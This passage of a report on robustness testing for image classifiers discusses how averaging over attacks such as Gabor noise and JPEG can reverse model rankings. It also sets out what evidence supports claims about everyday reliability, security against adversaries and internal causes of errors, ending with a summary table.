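DINOv2 leads by 1.9 points because its 38-point lead on Kaleidoscope cancels its 38-point deficit on JPEG. Without Kaleidoscope, the means would be 25.1% for DINOv2 and 28.3% for ViT-base, which reverses the order. Adding a ninth attack with the same results as JPEG would also put ViT-base ahead, by 2.6 points. (DINOv2's figures may also be too high, given how poorly PGD searched for its weaknesses in the pixel tests.)

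UA2 is the expected accuracy when each of the eight attacks occurs equally often at medium strength. Few users face that mixture. A user can calculate $\sum_A w_A\,\mathrm{Acc}(A)$ for a more realistic one, using weights $w_A$ that add up to 1, but only if the tester publishes the accuracy for each attack.

The choice of distortion sizes affects a score in the same way. Kang and colleagues warn that testing too many or too few sizes in one range can make an attack look artificially strong or weak. The illustrative model with a Gabor UAR of 65 would score 89 if tested only on the three smallest sizes and 19 if tested only on the three largest.

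Researchers in other fields have found the same problem with averages. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026), a benchmark of models that work with sensor data, reports that a model that leads under one type of failure may be among the worst affected under another. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) notes that a mean can hide a severe failure in one scenario, and ranks models by their worst scenario instead. *VLM-RobustBench* ranks models by a mean, but assesses the risk of deploying them by the worst drop and the rate of severe failures. None of these benchmarks tests Gabor noise, but averages can mislead in the same way here, as the comparison of DINOv2 with ViT-base shows.

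### Matching the test to the claim

People cite robustness scores for claims about everyday reliability, about security and about what goes on inside a network, and each needs different evidence.

For everyday reliability, ISO's draft requires a description of the intended domain of use and the perturbations likely there, and a threshold set before the test. Suppose the threshold is an added error of 5 points. Inception v3 would fail under the median Gabor pattern and narrowly pass under white noise, which adds 4.7 points. A margin of error of even half a point would make that pass doubtful, so the tester should require the whole range within the margin of error to lie below the threshold. The draft also calls for tests of meaningful combinations of perturbations, such as stripes in poor light. NIST (2026) presents TEVV-Athlon, a framework for assessing AI systems' real-world outcomes with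 tests that evaluators can adapt to each application.

The reliability of a security claim depends on how hard the tester tried to break the network. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises a checklist by Carlini and colleagues, which includes using attacks adapted to the defence, using diverse attacks, and checking that each attack has converged. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that many models that had seemed reliable did significantly worse against AutoAttack. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) write that mismatched models, unverified attack code and unequal computing budgets can create a false sense of security. They built AttackBench to rank implementations of gradient attacks under the same conditions.

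For Gabor noise, the tester has to apply the same checklist to the search over stripes, because AutoAttack covers only pixel changes.

Error rates cannot establish what inside a network causes its errors, and neither can a visual resemblance between the noise and the network's filters. Interpretability methods could provide more direct evidence, but according to ISO's draft, their results apply to one input at a time and can be hard to generalise. A stronger test would be to suppress the suspected units and check whether the noise then causes fewer extra errors.

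| Claim | Patterns | Checks | Result to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network is reliable in everyday use | Random patterns as strong and as common as the disturbances in the intended setting, plus photographs of real disturbances | Clean photographs with the same preprocessing; a threshold set in advance | Added error for each kind of noise, its distribution over patterns, and intervals that allow for the choice of both patterns and photographs |
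| The network is secure against an adversary | Patterns optimised against the whole system, including any input filter, by several search methods | More steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling; patterns borrowed from other networks; people who confirm that the objects are still recognisable | Share of images that withstand every attack, for each budget and number of queries |
| A particular feature inside the network causes the errors | Pairs of patterns that differ in one property, with matched controls | Suppression of the suspected units, compared with suppression of equally many random units in the same layer | Change in added error after each suppression, repeated on new photographs and other networks |
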